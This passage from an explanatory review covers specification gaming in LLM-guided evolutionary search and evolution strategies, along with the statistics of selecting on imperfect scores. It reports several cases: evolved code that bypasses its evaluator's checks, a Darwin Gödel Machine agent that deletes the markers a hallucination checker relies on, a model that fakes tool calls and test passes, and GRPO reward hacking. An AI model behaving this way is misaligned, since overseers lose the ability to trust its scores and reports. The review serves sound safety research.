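A language model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every word or word fragment in its prompt. This store, the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model's weights. An eviction policy determines which entries to discard. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), Poudel, Wu and colleagues used OpenEvolve to write such policies and scored each by how well a model with a reduced cache answered questions about long texts.

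In one set of four runs, two produced policies that scored 95.6 when set to discard 88% of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with its full cache, and the researchers inspected the policies because the loss was suspiciously small. They found that neither policy had discarded anything. The code was supposed to sort the entries by importance and return only the top $k$. A mutation had deleted the few characters that selected those $k$ entries, so the function returned every index, and the evaluator did not check how many it returned.

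Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters and tested both policies again.

| Policy | Score when told to discard 88% |
|---|---|
| Full cache, nothing discarded | 95.7 |
| Either evolved policy, as found | 95.6 |
| FRC, the researchers' best policy | 84.6 |
| ChunkKV, an existing method | 69.2 |
| One evolved policy, repaired | 68.2 |
| ExpectedAttention, an existing method | 42.2 |
| The other evolved policy, repaired | 27.0 |

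So one of the two apparent winners was worse than every existing method the researchers tested. The loophole hid this because a policy that keeps every entry performs the same however badly it ranks them. Once such a policy led the search, improving its ranking no longer raised the score.

The same trick reappeared in a longer run, where the researchers had tried to confine changes to the ranking formula. Comments in the code marked the part that the language model could edit, and the selection step was outside it. At iteration 1,073, the best program was legitimate and scored 90.7. At iteration 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 replaced it. The language model had rewritten the selection step, which again returned every index. OpenEvolve didn't enforce the markers, and its standard prompt never mentioned them. The evaluator also still lacked an effective check on the number of entries.

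These failures show little ingenuity. Random mutation could also delete a few characters, much as GenProg's random edits disabled its evaluator. Poudel and colleagues suspect that a language model with stronger reasoning would respect an unenforced boundary more often, but they didn't test this. They therefore recommend that the software itself reject any edit outside the permitted region.

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times from its AI CUDA Engineer, which combined a language model with evolutionary selection to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Outside users tested some of the kernels and found that the reported gains were false. Sakana AI then published a correction. The search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company also found other exploits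 in the benchmark tasks and said it had since closed many of the loopholes. Its own tests couldn't reveal the fault because it had checked the results with the same flawed code that selected them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The closest documented case of an evolutionary search gaming a safety-type score comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues built to improve coding agents (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025). These agents are programs that let a language model read files, edit them and run commands. The search changes the code around the model, including its prompts, tools and sequence of steps, but leaves the model's weights fixed.

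In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines its own test logs, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. In the main experiment, 80 iterations raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, from 20% to 50%.

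An appendix describes a separate run in which Zhang and colleagues tested whether the search could reduce a failure of honesty they call hallucinated tool use. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. When its input grew very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed, although it had run none of them. Zhang and colleagues present the experiment as a first attempt to direct self-improvement at safety. Engineers have since used a similar search to evolve misuse detectors for Google's Gemini models.

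The researchers detected the fake calls using special markers, which an agent's code inserted into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. Fake calls tended to imitate real ones, including the markers, so the checker looked for markers in Claude's own plain text, where they could appear only if Claude had made up a call.

Each agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks. The researchers thought three were enough because an agent that hallucinated on one would probably hallucinate on others. An agent earned one point on a task if no hallucination was detected, and a second point if it also used tools in every call to Claude. Its final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.0. To guard against gaming, the researchers hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification and told them not to change the markers.

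The run lasted 150 iterations and produced two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result, without gaming the measure. Its ancestors had first improved the logging so that the code could better detect fake tool calls, and had then tried fixes such as deleting a call from the output when no tool had run. This is only a partial fix, because Claude can still write a fake call, but it stops the call from reaching the user.

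Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. The second removed the code that wrote the markers and changed the format in which tool use was recorded. With no markers to imitate, fake tool calls no longer contained the text that the checker detected. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent had not solved the underlying problem.

The changed code looks like ordinary tidying, with a comment about using a structured format instead of text markers. It is therefore hard to tell whether the language model was trying to defeat a checker it couldn't see or just reorganizing the log. Selection would have rewarded the change either way. Anyone who kept the top-scoring agent without reading its code would have chosen agent 114 over the more honest agent 96.

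Zhang and colleagues say that gaming was more frequent when they did not hide the checking code, but they give no figures. Hiding the code evidently reduced gaming but did not prevent it. The checker relied on markers produced by the candidate's own code, so a candidate could remove the evidence without knowing how the checker used it. The GenProg program that deleted the files of correct answers could also alter what its checker relied on.

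A search over weights can't edit logging code, but its candidates control the text that a safety checker reads. If a merged model still faked tool calls but wrote them without the markers, the same checker would find no hallucination. The cause would also be harder to find, because nobody can read a change to billions of weights the way Zhang and colleagues read the few changed lines that showed what agent 114 had done.

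This case is limited evidence because it comes from one run with three tasks per agent, and the researchers don't say how many of the other agents gamed the score. The score also measured a narrow kind of honesty, not resistance to harmful requests.

### How much depends on evolution

All these systems breed new programs from old ones. A simpler method is to ask a language model for many independent programs and keep the best. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They analysed 600 evolutionary runs across five tasks and three search methods, using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. Earlier comparisons had usually given both sides the same number of programs, which favours evolution because its prompts contain earlier programs and so use far more tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Each evolved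 program took about six times as many tokens as an independent one.

When both sides had the same number of tokens, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher on 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. On the other three it was 23 to 28% higher, and all three involved a geometry puzzle in which small changes to a good program keep raising its score. But the result depends on the language model, and with Google's gemini-2.5-flash, evolution led by an average of 30% on the three tasks tested. Evolution was also still improving when the main comparison stopped, so a longer run might have favoured it more.

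With some models and tasks, then, the number of scored attempts may matter more than the evolutionary procedure. If so, drawing thousands of independent candidates and keeping the top scorer would carry almost as much risk of exploiting a loophole as evolving them. This is an inference, because Oved and colleagues compared the best scores each method reached and did not compare how often each method gamed its evaluator.

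They did audit the evolutionary runs, and their counts are the closest these case reports come to a rate of specification gaming. In the most dramatic case, a program meant to schedule 300 transactions scheduled only three and scored about five times as high as the baseline. The table shows how many of the checked gpt-5-mini runs had a best program that exploited its evaluator.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs affected |
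|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Data broadcasting | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Data broadcasting | A plan that misreported its own cost | 2 of 113 |
| Scheduling requests to language models | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Geometry puzzle | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

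Once a run had found the scheduling exploit, breeding spread it. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates had the same false score. Much of the search therefore went into copying one bug. Independent sampling can't copy a bug this way because its programs have no parents. Oved and colleagues checked 118 winning programs from runs with gemini-2.5-flash on this task, and none used the exploit.

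The misreported costs were harder to catch. The simulator calculated the cost of a broadcast from prices the candidate had submitted, so running the program again gave the same false result. Only a comparison with the real network's prices revealed the problem. The two tasks with no exploits had evaluators that checked that every output was valid. The language model and the search methods were the same across these six rows, so the large differences in gaming probably came from the tasks and their evaluators.

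## What theory says about selecting on an imperfect score

An evaluator without loopholes can still mislead a search if its scores contain random error, because the best score is usually partly due to error in the candidate's favour. For a fixed list of candidates, a short calculation gives the size of this effect. Overfitting can grow much faster when each score influences the next proposal. The effect of a loophole is harder to predict because it depends on which behaviours the search can reach.

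### The winner's curse

Suppose a search scores $K$ candidates, and each score is the candidate's true quality plus an independent error. The errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The chance that a single error exceeds $t$ standard deviations is roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$, so about $Ke^{-t^2/2}$ of the candidates will have an error that large. The largest error lies near the point where this number falls to one:

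$$K e^{-t^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{2\log K}.$$

The largest error is therefore about $s\sqrt{2\log K}$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. This estimate is a little too high for searches of realistic size, because the rough tail formula omits a factor that makes large errors rarer.

| Candidates | $\sqrt{2\log K}$ | True average of the largest error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
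| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26 | 4.86 |

For example, a team might make 1,000 merged models, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and test each one on its own random sample of 250 questions. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/250}$, or 3.2 percentage points. The best score will be about 3.24 standard errors too high, so the winner will appear to be about 60% accurate. On new questions, its accuracy will fall back to 50%. Testing each model on 1,000 questions would halve the false gain to about 5 points.

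Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If true quality also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation $q$, then on average a fraction $q^2/(q^2+s^2)$ of the lead is genuine. Suppose the merges' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 3.2 points around 50%, the same as the standard error. The winner would then score about 64% and have a true accuracy of about 57%. In this model, random error makes selection less effective, but the winner is still better on average than a merge picked at random.

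Correlation between candidates reduces the winner's curse. Merges of the same source models tend to get the same questions right, so their errors on a shared test are partly correlated. The shared part of the error raises or lowers every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which merge is selected. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the winner's average overstatement is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.9, the best of the 1,000 equal merges would score about 53% on average instead of 60%. All the scores will still be too high if the test happens to be unusually easy for the whole family.

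Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, found this kind of correlation in a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. When they split the test data in different ways, the scores of the top 50 entries mostly rose or fell together. They attribute this to related models that failed on roughly the same photos.

A cruder guarantee requires neither bell curves nor independent candidates. If a team fixes its $K$ candidates before seeing the $n$ test questions, then the chance that any score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

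$$2K e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

To be 95% sure that all 1,000 scores are within 3 points of their true values, the team needs about 5,900 questions. For a million candidates, it needs about 9,700. The number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so random error does not make a large search over a fixed list especially dangerous.

### Rare flaws and the best-of-n bound

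Unlike random error, a defect in the score can give a few candidates a very large advantage. Suppose one random merge in 1,000 triggers a bug that gives it full marks. A search over 100 random merges has about a 10% chance of including such a merge. The chance is 63% with 1,000 merges and over 99% with 5,000. A search that includes one will select it. While the chance of including one is small, doubling the number of candidates nearly doubles that chance but barely changes the false gain from random error.

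The same arithmetic limits what one round of selection can do. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws $n$ outputs from a fixed model and returns the one with the highest score. It can't return anything that the model would never produce, and it makes any particular output at most $n$ times as likely as before. Researchers usually measure the overall shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over the outputs that selection returns, where $p$ is an output's original probability and $q$ is its probability after selection. For best-of-n sampling,

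$$\text{KL} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula comes from ranking all possible outputs by score. Let $u$ be an output's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single random output, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, it has density $nu^{n-1}$, which concentrates near 1. The divergence between the two distributions is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ over the best-of-$n$ distribution, which equals $\log n$ plus $n-1$ times the average of $\log u$. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 12.8 for a million.

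Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many earlier papers had treated it as exact. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however many samples the program draws. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so rare that the program almost never draws the same one twice, which is typical of long texts.

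The bound also applies when the program draws whole models, such as random merge recipes, and keeps the best. It limits how far selection shifts the distribution of recipes, but not how differently the chosen merge behaves from its source models, because a single random recipe may already produce a very unusual model.

### When each score guides the next proposal

In an evolutionary search, scores on the test questions influence later candidates, so the list of candidates isn't fixed in advance. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of the data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, name hyperparameter tuning as a prominent example.

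Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a contest leaderboard that shows how much difference this can make. The contest has $n$ hidden yes/no answers. An attacker who knows nothing about the subject submits $k$ random lists of guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes their majority vote on each question. The kept lists beat chance by about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ on average. Voting combines these small advantages, so the final list beats 50% by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$.

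With 250 questions and 1,000 random lists, the best single list would score about 60%, as in the merge example. The majority vote would score about 87% because it combines information about the answers from all 1,000 scores. Both have a true accuracy of 50%. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on simulated data with 12,000 random labels and used 4,000 of them for the leaderboard. The final list scored well above chance on those 4,000 and stayed at chance on the other 8,000.

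The number of things a search can adjust also matters. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, give an example with $n$ data points that each have $d$ attributes, all of them pure noise with a true average of zero. An analyst finds out whether each attribute's average in the sample is positive or negative, and then combines all the attributes using those signs. Every such combination is truly worth zero, but this one appears to be worth

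$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi n}}.$$

With 1,000 attributes and 250 data points, the formula gives about 1.6, while the best single attribute would appear to be worth only about 0.2. The analyst adapted only once, after seeing the signs. The formula suggests that a search over 64 merge coefficients can overfit the same questions more than a search over six, though real coefficients don't act as independently as these attributes.

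Splitting the data into a training set and a holdout doesn't solve the problem if the analyst consults the holdout along the way. In their 2015 paper, Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 attributes. The labels were random, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate. The analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets. A classifier built from the 500 strongest of these scored over 63% on both sets. The standard error of a score on 10,000 examples is half a percentage point, so a false gain of 13 points is far too large to be ordinary sampling error.

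For a fixed list of candidates, the number of test examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For an adaptive search that sees plain averages, it can grow in direct proportion to that number, as Dwork and colleagues point out in the 2014 paper. These are worst cases, constructed to make overfitting as bad as possible. An evolution strategy resembles these constructions because it averages many random changes weighted by their scores. But the leaderboard attacker can set each answer separately, whereas a change to a model's weights alters many answers at once, so there may be no nearby weights that produce the pattern of answers needed to inflate the score.

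Real adaptive searches often overfit far less. In the Kaggle photo contest, 200 teams made nearly 1,800 valid submissions against 3,600 public labels, and Blum and Hardt found little overfitting. They suggest that reusing the labels is sometimes harmless because a person who checks only whether the latest entry clearly beats the previous best learns very little about the hidden answers. Their Ladder algorithm enforces this by releasing a new score only after a clear improvement.

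### How much a ranking reveals

Many evolutionary searches use scores only to decide which candidates are better than others. This limits how quickly they can learn anything, including the test answers. Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, derive the limit by counting. A comparison has two outcomes, so after $c$ comparisons the search can have taken at most $2^c$ different paths. Suppose the best setting could be anywhere in a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. To find it to within a distance $\varepsilon$, the search must be able to give about $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ different answers. So it needs

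$$2^c \ge (1/\varepsilon)^d,$$

and each comparison can shrink the remaining error by a factor of $2^{-1/d}$ at best. With six merge coefficients, halving the error takes at least six comparisons. With seven billion weights, it takes at least seven billion.

When a search keeps $\mu$ of its $\lambda$ candidates, the only information it gets from the scores is which ones survived, and there are $\binom{\lambda}{\mu}$ possible outcomes. Keeping only the best of 30 candidates provides less than 5 bits per generation, and keeping the best 15 provides at most about 27. A full ranking of all 30 could provide about 108 bits, and Teytaud and Gelly prove that in some cases a search can use the extra information to converge faster.

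This limit doesn't contradict the success of evolution strategies that adjust billions of weights with 30 copies per round. It doesn't cover methods that use the scores themselves, as Qiu and colleagues do, and it applies to finding a single best point that could be anywhere in the space. Finding a region that fills a fraction $v$ of the space takes a minimum of about $\log_2(1/v)$ comparisons, which is only about 20 for a region that fills a millionth of the space. Around a trained model, useful weights may fill a region at least that large, and so may weights that exploit a bug.

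A search also overfits less if it learns little from the test. In the 2015 paper, Dwork and colleagues show that if $b$ bits are enough to record everything a search learned from the test, the search can overfit no more than if it had tested $2^b$ fixed candidates. A search that keeps the best of 30 candidates for ten generations has at most $30^{10}$ possible end points. With 250 questions and 95% confidence, the earlier guarantee then puts the final score within 27 points of the truth. Testing 300 fixed candidates takes the same number of trials, but the margin is 14 points. If the search runs for 100 generations, its margin grows to 83 points, which is useless for a score between 0 and 100. The actual error would probably be much smaller, but on a test this short, using only rankings isn't enough to guarantee that.

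### Distance from the starting model

A common intuition is that a search becomes more likely to game its evaluator as it moves further from the starting model, because the evaluator is less reliable on unfamiliar behaviour. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, examines this for weight training, selection among outputs and changes to prompts. Let $\pi$ describe how likely a system is to give each output, and let $\pi_0$ describe the starting model. The gap $g(\pi)$ is the system's average score minus its average true reward, and $d$ is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_0$. If the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width $M$, then

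$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{d/2}.$$

When the score and the true reward both run from 0 to 1, errors run from −1 to 1, so $M$ is at most 2. A system with a divergence of 0.01 can then have a gap at most 0.14 larger than the starting model's. But the bound soon becomes too loose to use as divergence grows. Best-of-n sampling with only four outputs allows a divergence of 0.64, for which the bound is 1.13, more than the largest possible gap. Wahi also proves a more general version. If the size of the gap at each distance stays below a ceiling that rises with distance, then no system a method can reach has a gap above the ceiling at the greatest distance the method can reach.

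Such a ceiling can't establish which of two methods is safer, as one of Wahi's examples shows. A model gives three outputs with equal probability. All three are truly worth 0, but the scorer gives the middle one a score of 1, so the starting gap is 1/3. Each method can keep the starting model or make one change. Method A can change the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a divergence of 0.280 from the start. Method B can change them to about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a divergence of 0.013. A's change makes the overrated output less likely, so its largest gap is still the original 1/3. B's change makes that output more likely and raises the gap to 0.40, so B is more exploitable even though its maximum divergence is about 20 times smaller.

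The comparison is simple only when one method can reach every system that the other can. The first method's largest possible gap is then at least as big as the other's, because it can also reach the system where the other's gap is largest. A particular search over the larger set might still never find that system.

A second example has five outputs and two faulty scorers. Scorer A overrates two rare outputs, while scorer B overrates the most common one.

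| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Best-of-n selection with scorer A first helps and then does harm. Applying it to these numbers gives the following averages.

| Outputs sampled | Average score from A | Average true reward |
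|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With a few samples, selection mostly replaces the worthless output a with the good output c. With more samples, the rare outputs d and e appear more often, and scorer A scores both higher than c. The average score keeps rising, so somebody watching only the score would see no reason to stop at eight samples. With scorer B, even two samples lower the average true reward, from 0.31 to 0.18, because the output it scores highest was already the most common.

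Wahi also tried two other kinds of optimization on this example. One can shift probability freely among the five outputs and stands in for weight training. With scorer A, its true reward rose to about 0.67, then fell to 0.40 by the end of the test. Selection ended lower, at 0.10, but Wahi did not push the two methods equally hard, so this doesn't show that selection is more dangerous. The other method stands in for prompting and can shift probability in only one fixed pattern. This restriction kept it from concentrating on scorer A's rare flaw, and it ended with a true reward of 0.60, but the restriction didn't protect it from scorer B's more common flaw, and there it ended at 0.04.

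These calculations use invented numbers, so they can't show how often real searches follow either pattern. An inaccurate score doesn't have to cause a decline. For example, a scorer that adds 0.2 to every true reward does no harm, because it still ranks every output correctly.

### Selection over many generations

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, asks where selection leads if it continues indefinitely. In this model, each AI program designs its successors, and a program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people decide it receives. Harris represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree in which no program appears twice.

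Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If every program can design only one successor, and that successor is always worse than its parent, fitness falls despite selection. Harris therefore adds a condition called $\eta$-locking, under which every program has a chance of at least $\eta$ of producing a "locked" copy of itself that then produces only identical copies. This stops the population from losing a good design. Many evolutionary searches similarly carry their best candidates forward unchanged. If fitness also has an upper limit, $\eta$-locking ensures that almost the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness it can reach, $f^*$.

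People care about a program's benefit to them, which may differ from its fitness. Let $\mu(f)$ be the average benefit to people from programs with fitness $f$. Harris proves that if $\mu$ is bounded and continuous, the population's expected benefit approaches $\mu(f^*)$. The long-run outcome therefore depends on how beneficial programs are at the very top of the fitness range, even if fitness and benefit are strongly correlated over the rest of the range.

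Suppose a team selects merges by refusal rate. Among merges that score between 60% and 98%, a higher score usually means a safer model. Above 98%, most merges are broken, and their timeouts count as refusals. The score would predict safety well in a check on ordinary merges, but a long enough search would select the broken ones.

The result also fails if a single bad program can cause unlimited harm, because the few programs far from $f^*$ can then dominate the expected outcome even when nearly all programs are close to it.

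In another version of the model, a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. The two parts can vary independently, so total fitness is highest only when both parts are. Under $\eta$-locking and limited fitness, selection therefore maximizes capability and deception together. This argument depends on independence, because if programs could become more deceptive only by becoming less capable, the highest total might involve little deception.

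Harris suggests that objective, automated tests could remove the selection pressure to deceive people, though programs could still game the tests. For instance, all the judges in an automated panel might share a flaw. The model also omits communication between programs and any recombination of their code, so it doesn't directly describe evolutionary merging. Because its results concern the limit of endless generations, they don't indicate how soon a search of 50 or 100 generations would run into trouble.

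### Gradients and reachable flaws

These results suggest that a lack of gradients gives a search only limited protection against gaming its evaluator. A search that uses only rankings gains few bits of information per generation, so it would almost certainly never find an exploit that required one precise setting of billions of weights. But the same limit applies to useful behaviour. A search that can find a region of good weights can also find a region of exploitative weights of the same size, if the scores lead toward it equally well. The leaderboard attack and Wahi's best-of-n example use no gradients, and in GenProg's case a single random edit was enough to delete the files of correct answers.

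Reinforcement learning, the usual gradient-based alternative, treats the reward as a black box, just as an evolution strategy does. Which method finds more flaws in the reward depends on which behaviours each one tries, how far each one moves the model, and how much optimization each one does. For example, a short reinforcement-learning run with a strict limit on KL divergence may exploit a flaw less than a long evolutionary search.

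An optimizer won't necessarily find every flaw in its evaluator, because there may be no reachable candidate that exploits the flaw. A search over six merge coefficients can produce only the models those coefficients define, and if none of those models triggers a bug, more generations won't help. A reachable exploit may also be too rare to find. If one candidate in a billion has it and the search tests 1,000 independent candidates, the chance of finding it is about one in a million. An adaptive search can do much better if partial versions of the exploit raise the score, because each generation can build on the last. Otherwise, it has to find the whole exploit by chance.

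A team can roughly estimate how common an exploit is by inspecting the behavior of random candidates drawn before any selection, but the sample has to be large. If the team inspects 300 random merges and finds no exploit, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one merge in 100 has one. At a rate of one in 100, a search over 1,000 merges would include ten with an exploit on average.

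## Experiments that evolve all the weights of a language model

To learn whether an evolution strategy (ES) exploits a faulty score more or less often than reinforcement learning does, researchers have to train the same model with each method on the same score, because theory can't settle the question. This became practical for language models in September 2025, when Qiu and colleagues showed that 30 noisy copies of the model per round were enough to train it. Earlier teams had used 10,000 or more copies per round on much smaller networks.

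The main task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. On all seven models, ES beat every reinforcement-learning program it was compared with. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it solved 66.8% of the puzzles, while the best reinforcement-learning program solved 57.5%.

The size of this lead depends heavily on which implementation of reinforcement learning ES is compared with. In the first version of the paper, reinforcement learning barely improved the smallest model, which ended below 1%, while ES reached 14.4%. The February 2026 version includes other implementations, the best of which reached 13.5%. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the two methods on four tasks and two small models. Reinforcement learning scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually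 by less than five points. Comparisons of how often each method games a reward may be just as sensitive to implementation quality.

### A reward for short answers

The experiment that bears on gaming used Qwen-2.5-7B and a deliberately incomplete reward. If $y$ is the model's answer and $s$ is the shortest correct answer, the reward is

$$R = -\,|\text{len}(y) - \text{len}(s)|,$$

where len counts characters. Correctness earns nothing, so this evaluator has an omission. There were only two training prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, and any single character got full marks. The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The listed answer was "No", although "Yes" follows from the question's own premises and would have lost a point for being one letter longer.

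Qiu and colleagues compared ES with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of gradient-based reinforcement learning. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and uses gradients to make the better answers more likely. Engineers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by KL divergence and multiplied by a strength $\beta$. ES had no such penalty. Both methods ran for 1,000 rounds with 30 answers per prompt, and the researchers repeated each setting four times with different random seeds. They tested the resulting models on eight new prompts, such as a request for the capital of France.

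When the penalty was weak or absent, GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of nonsensical symbols. Stronger penalties prevented this behavior, which never occurred with ES.

| Method | Average reward | Average KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.0167$ | 0.911 | 1.591 | None |
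| GRPO, $\beta = 0.0464$ | 0.881 | 1.384 | None |
| ES, $\sigma = 0.001$ | 0.889 | 0.274 | None |
| ES, $\sigma = 0.0015$ | 0.919 | 0.813 | None |

The best answers receive a reward of about 1. At nearly the same reward, the second ES setting moved the model's outputs about half as far as GRPO did with $\beta = 0.0167$. ES's reward also varied less across runs, with a standard deviation below 0.01, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for GRPO.

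The averages exclude the runs that hacked the reward. This makes the first two rows look better than GRPO's typical result at those settings, and may explain why the KL divergence is lowest where there was no KL penalty.

This is evidence in favour of ES, but the two ES settings in the table had only eight runs between them. If ES hacked this reward in 30% of runs, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no hacking in eight runs. GRPO earned high rewards only at the highest learning rates tested, and Qiu and colleagues note that a high learning rate with a weak penalty often breaks the model. Some of GRPO's hacking may therefore be due to poor tuning.

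Qiu and colleagues also defined hacking narrowly, as output that looks like nonsense. A fluent wrong answer of the right length, such as "Milan" for the capital of France, exploits the reward's omission of correctness just as well as a string of symbols, but it wouldn't count as hacking under this definition. They used KL divergence as a stand-in for correctness, arguing that the two are strongly correlated.

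### Why noise might protect against exploits

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the two methods introduce randomness at different points. GRPO samples every token of every answer at random, so it has many chances to produce a symbol that earns reward, and it then makes that symbol more probable. In their version of ES, each noisy copy of the model always picks its most probable token, so the noise in the weights is the only source of variety.

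The second explanation is that ES rewards a region of weight space instead of a single point. On average, its updates climb

$$F_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,[R(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)],$$

which is the mean score of models scattered around $\theta$. If an exploit works only at very precise weights, most of the noisy copies around it will miss it and score badly.

In an invented model with one weight, an honest solution scores 0.8 across a wide range of values. An exploit scores 1 within half a standard deviation of the noise on either side of a certain value, and 0 outside that range. About 38% of the copies centred on the exploit land inside the range, so the average score of all the copies is 0.38, and ES does better at the honest solution. If the exploit works within two standard deviations, about 95% of the copies land inside, which raises the average to about 0.95, and ES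 does better at the exploit.

Qiu and colleagues' hypothesis is that noise in the weights smooths out a jagged reward, and they write that it still needs direct evidence. One test would be to add noise of the same size to the weights of the GRPO models that produced nonsense. If their rewards stayed high, the exploit would not be fragile, and something else must have kept ES away from it. Another test would be to let the ES copies sample their tokens at random, which would separate the two explanations.

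Even if the hypothesis is right, the search could still find exploits that survive noise, and many of the exploits that matter for a safety score probably would survive it. A model so damaged that it repeats one word until the time limit will usually still be damaged after a little more noise. Refusing every request is a simple behavior that doesn't seem to depend on precise weights. The Freiburg team's evolution strategy also scored noisy copies of a network, and it still found the Q\*bert bug.

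### Damage to abilities that the score omits

Even when an ES run doesn't exploit flaws in its score, it can change behaviour that the score doesn't measure. In January 2026, Abdi and colleagues reported training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 200 Countdown puzzles while tracking its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. With ES, the Countdown score levelled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling until it was about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

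Abdi and colleagues blamed the size and spread of the weight changes. After 500 rounds, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. GRPO changed about 95% of the weights by less than a millionth, whereas ES changed most of them by more than that.

In April 2026, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explained why ES moves so far. The random sideways movement in each round accumulates. After $T$ rounds with step size $\alpha$ and $N$ copies, $d$ weights that have no effect on the score will have moved a total distance of about

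$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}.$$

Hoy and colleagues trained a Qwen model with four billion weights on four tasks in turn, running 100 rounds of ES on each with $\alpha = 0.00075$ and 30 copies. With these numbers, the formula gives almost exactly the distances they measured.

| After task | Distance from the formula | Measured, ES | Measured, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Countdown | 87 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
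| 2. Mathematics | 122 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 3. Chemistry | 150 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 4. Reading comprehension | 173 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

An ES run with meaningless scores would have moved the weights about as far as this successful one did, so we can infer almost nothing from the distance about what the model learned. Using four times as many copies would halve the distance, so ES doesn't inherently require moving the weights this far.

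GRPO had no KL penalty in these experiments, so its short distances come from the method itself. The two methods reached similar accuracy despite the difference in distance, and blending the ES and GRPO weights in various proportions caused no sharp drop in accuracy. This suggests that both methods ended up in the same broad region of good weights. That counts slightly against the idea that ES finds a different kind of solution, though the methods were less likely to diverge on these tasks because the tasks rewarded correct answers.

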